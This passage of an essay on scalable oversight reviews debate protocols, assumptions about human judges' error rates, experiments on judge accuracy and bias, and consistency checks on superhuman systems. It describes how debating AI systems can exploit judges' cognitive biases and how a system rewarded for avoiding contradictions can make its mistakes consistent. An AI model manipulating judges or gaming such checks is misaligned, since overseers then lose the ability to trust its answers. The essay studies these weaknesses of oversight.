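Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and he asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question under debate. Irving's reply didn't address this, but in his detailed version developers copy Bob after the question is fixed, so Bob apparently chooses after seeing it. Making him choose earlier would help Alice, but it would also weaken the protection, because people's real mistakes may cluster on one subject. If people were wrong about everything to do with the safety of advanced AI and right about everything else, they could easily be wrong on fewer than 1% of ordinary questions and still decide every debate on that subject wrongly.

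### What newer protocols assume about people

One way to answer Dai is to count errors only among the questions a particular evaluation uses. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call an evaluation robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers to its questions change. With 99 studies and ε at 10%, at most 9 answers could change, however many other questions exist. But people must then be right about at least 90% of the evaluation's questions, even if it covers a subject they understand badly.

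Chen and colleagues suggest making evaluations more robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Neither step removes an error that everyone makes however the question is worded. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a protocol with a similar assumption on 50 images. The researchers chose these images because each evaluation could tolerate errors in an eighth of its answers, and they acknowledge that other images and more complex tasks may not meet this condition.

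The debate protocol that Li and colleagues propose doesn't let Alice use fragile arguments, because Bob can win by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few smaller claims. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, weighted by importance, and the debate continues on that claim, and so on until a person judges the last one. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least 26% of the time, and ten picks find at least one about 95% of the time.

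That protects people from a false argument by Alice, provided they can recognise a false claim. If all 17 studies have a flaw that people always overlook, Bob's picks won't expose it. The studies may also share a flaw, such as relying on the same faulty data. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, so it may not work for AI safety research.

Saving people's time can make each of their answers matter more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a dispute over a million-step calculation by reading about 23 bits (0s or 1s) of the debate. About 20 bits identify the disputed step, and the other three give its inputs and result. The proof assumes that the judge checks this step correctly. If she doesn't, there is no other answer to outweigh her mistake.

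*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that most of this theory treats people's judgements as correct by definition. The paper instead sets separate limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly.

In one of their examples, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and a person checks randomly chosen requirements. More checks make her more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one if she sometimes sees conflicts that aren't there. Suppose there are ten requirements and the schedule violates one. If she checks accurately, 40 random checks will all miss the violation only 1.5% of the time. But if each check also has a 1% chance of showing her a conflict where there is none, she will reject a perfect schedule 33% of the time.

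Zhang and colleagues leave the two limits to be set for each application. This is feasible for a schedule, where anyone can count the requirements and test how well people check them, but for a question whose answer no one can check, setting the limits is as hard as choosing ε.

### How judges do in experiments

Judges in actual debates make far more mistakes than the 1% in these examples. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among judges with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. When a single AI system argued for one answer instead, the accuracy of mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Even after debate, judges were wrong about 30% of the time. But they were judging whole claims, and people should do better on the small questions at the end of a well-designed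 debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also supports using human judges, but not replacing them with weaker AI models. Comparing debate with a single adviser may make debate look more effective than it is. Recchia and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where debate did better, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. They knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading AI model that chose its own answer.

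Debaters can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates manipulated to trigger a bias. The 86 most confident judges were right less than half the time. With each extra point on the confidence scale, the odds of choosing the side that the bias favoured rose by 19%, although the true effect could be close to zero. Judges who reported more experience with debates were no more accurate. Developers therefore can't assume that choosing confident or experienced judges will bring the error rate below ε.

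### Looking for contradictions

Consistency checks can reveal some errors even when no one knows any of the true answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed them for AI systems that outperform people. Evaluators ask a system related questions whose true answers must fit together. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

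Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the program should give every version the same score. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, its scores for versions of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even a beginner can see that at least one score in each of those 180 must be badly wrong.

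An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A system can therefore seem very reliable on random positions, which are like ordinary questions, and still have many more errors that an opponent could find by steering the questions.

Developers could use the same method on human evaluators, including in cases where no one can check the answer. Suppose evaluators answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof is valid, and some time later answer the opposite of each one, such as whether the proof is invalid. If they say yes to both or no to both in 60 pairs, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. At least 60 of the 2,000 answers, or 3%, are then wrong, which rules out a 1% limit on the error rate for these questions.

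The test can't confirm that the error rate is below a limit. In the other 940 pairs, the two answers are either both right or both wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. Someone who wrongly believes that a proof is valid will normally also deny that it is invalid. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 40% chance of winning and an 80% chance of getting through the group stage is consistent, even if the right figures are 20% and 60%. Fluri and colleagues designed their checks so that every contradiction is a real error, and accept that the checks will miss other errors.

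Systematic errors are especially likely to pass a consistency check, because people who rely on the same false belief every time give consistent answers. Rewarding a system for avoiding contradictions during training can add to the problem, because the system can earn the reward by making its mistakes consistent.

The most useful checks link an uncheckable question to one that someone can check. Suppose an evaluator accepts an explanation of why an AI system behaves safely and agrees that it implies the system will refuse a certain kind of request. Developers can then make such a request. If the system complies, the evaluator was wrong about either the explanation or what it implies. If the system refuses, the explanation has passed one test but could still be wrong about situations that no one can safely create.
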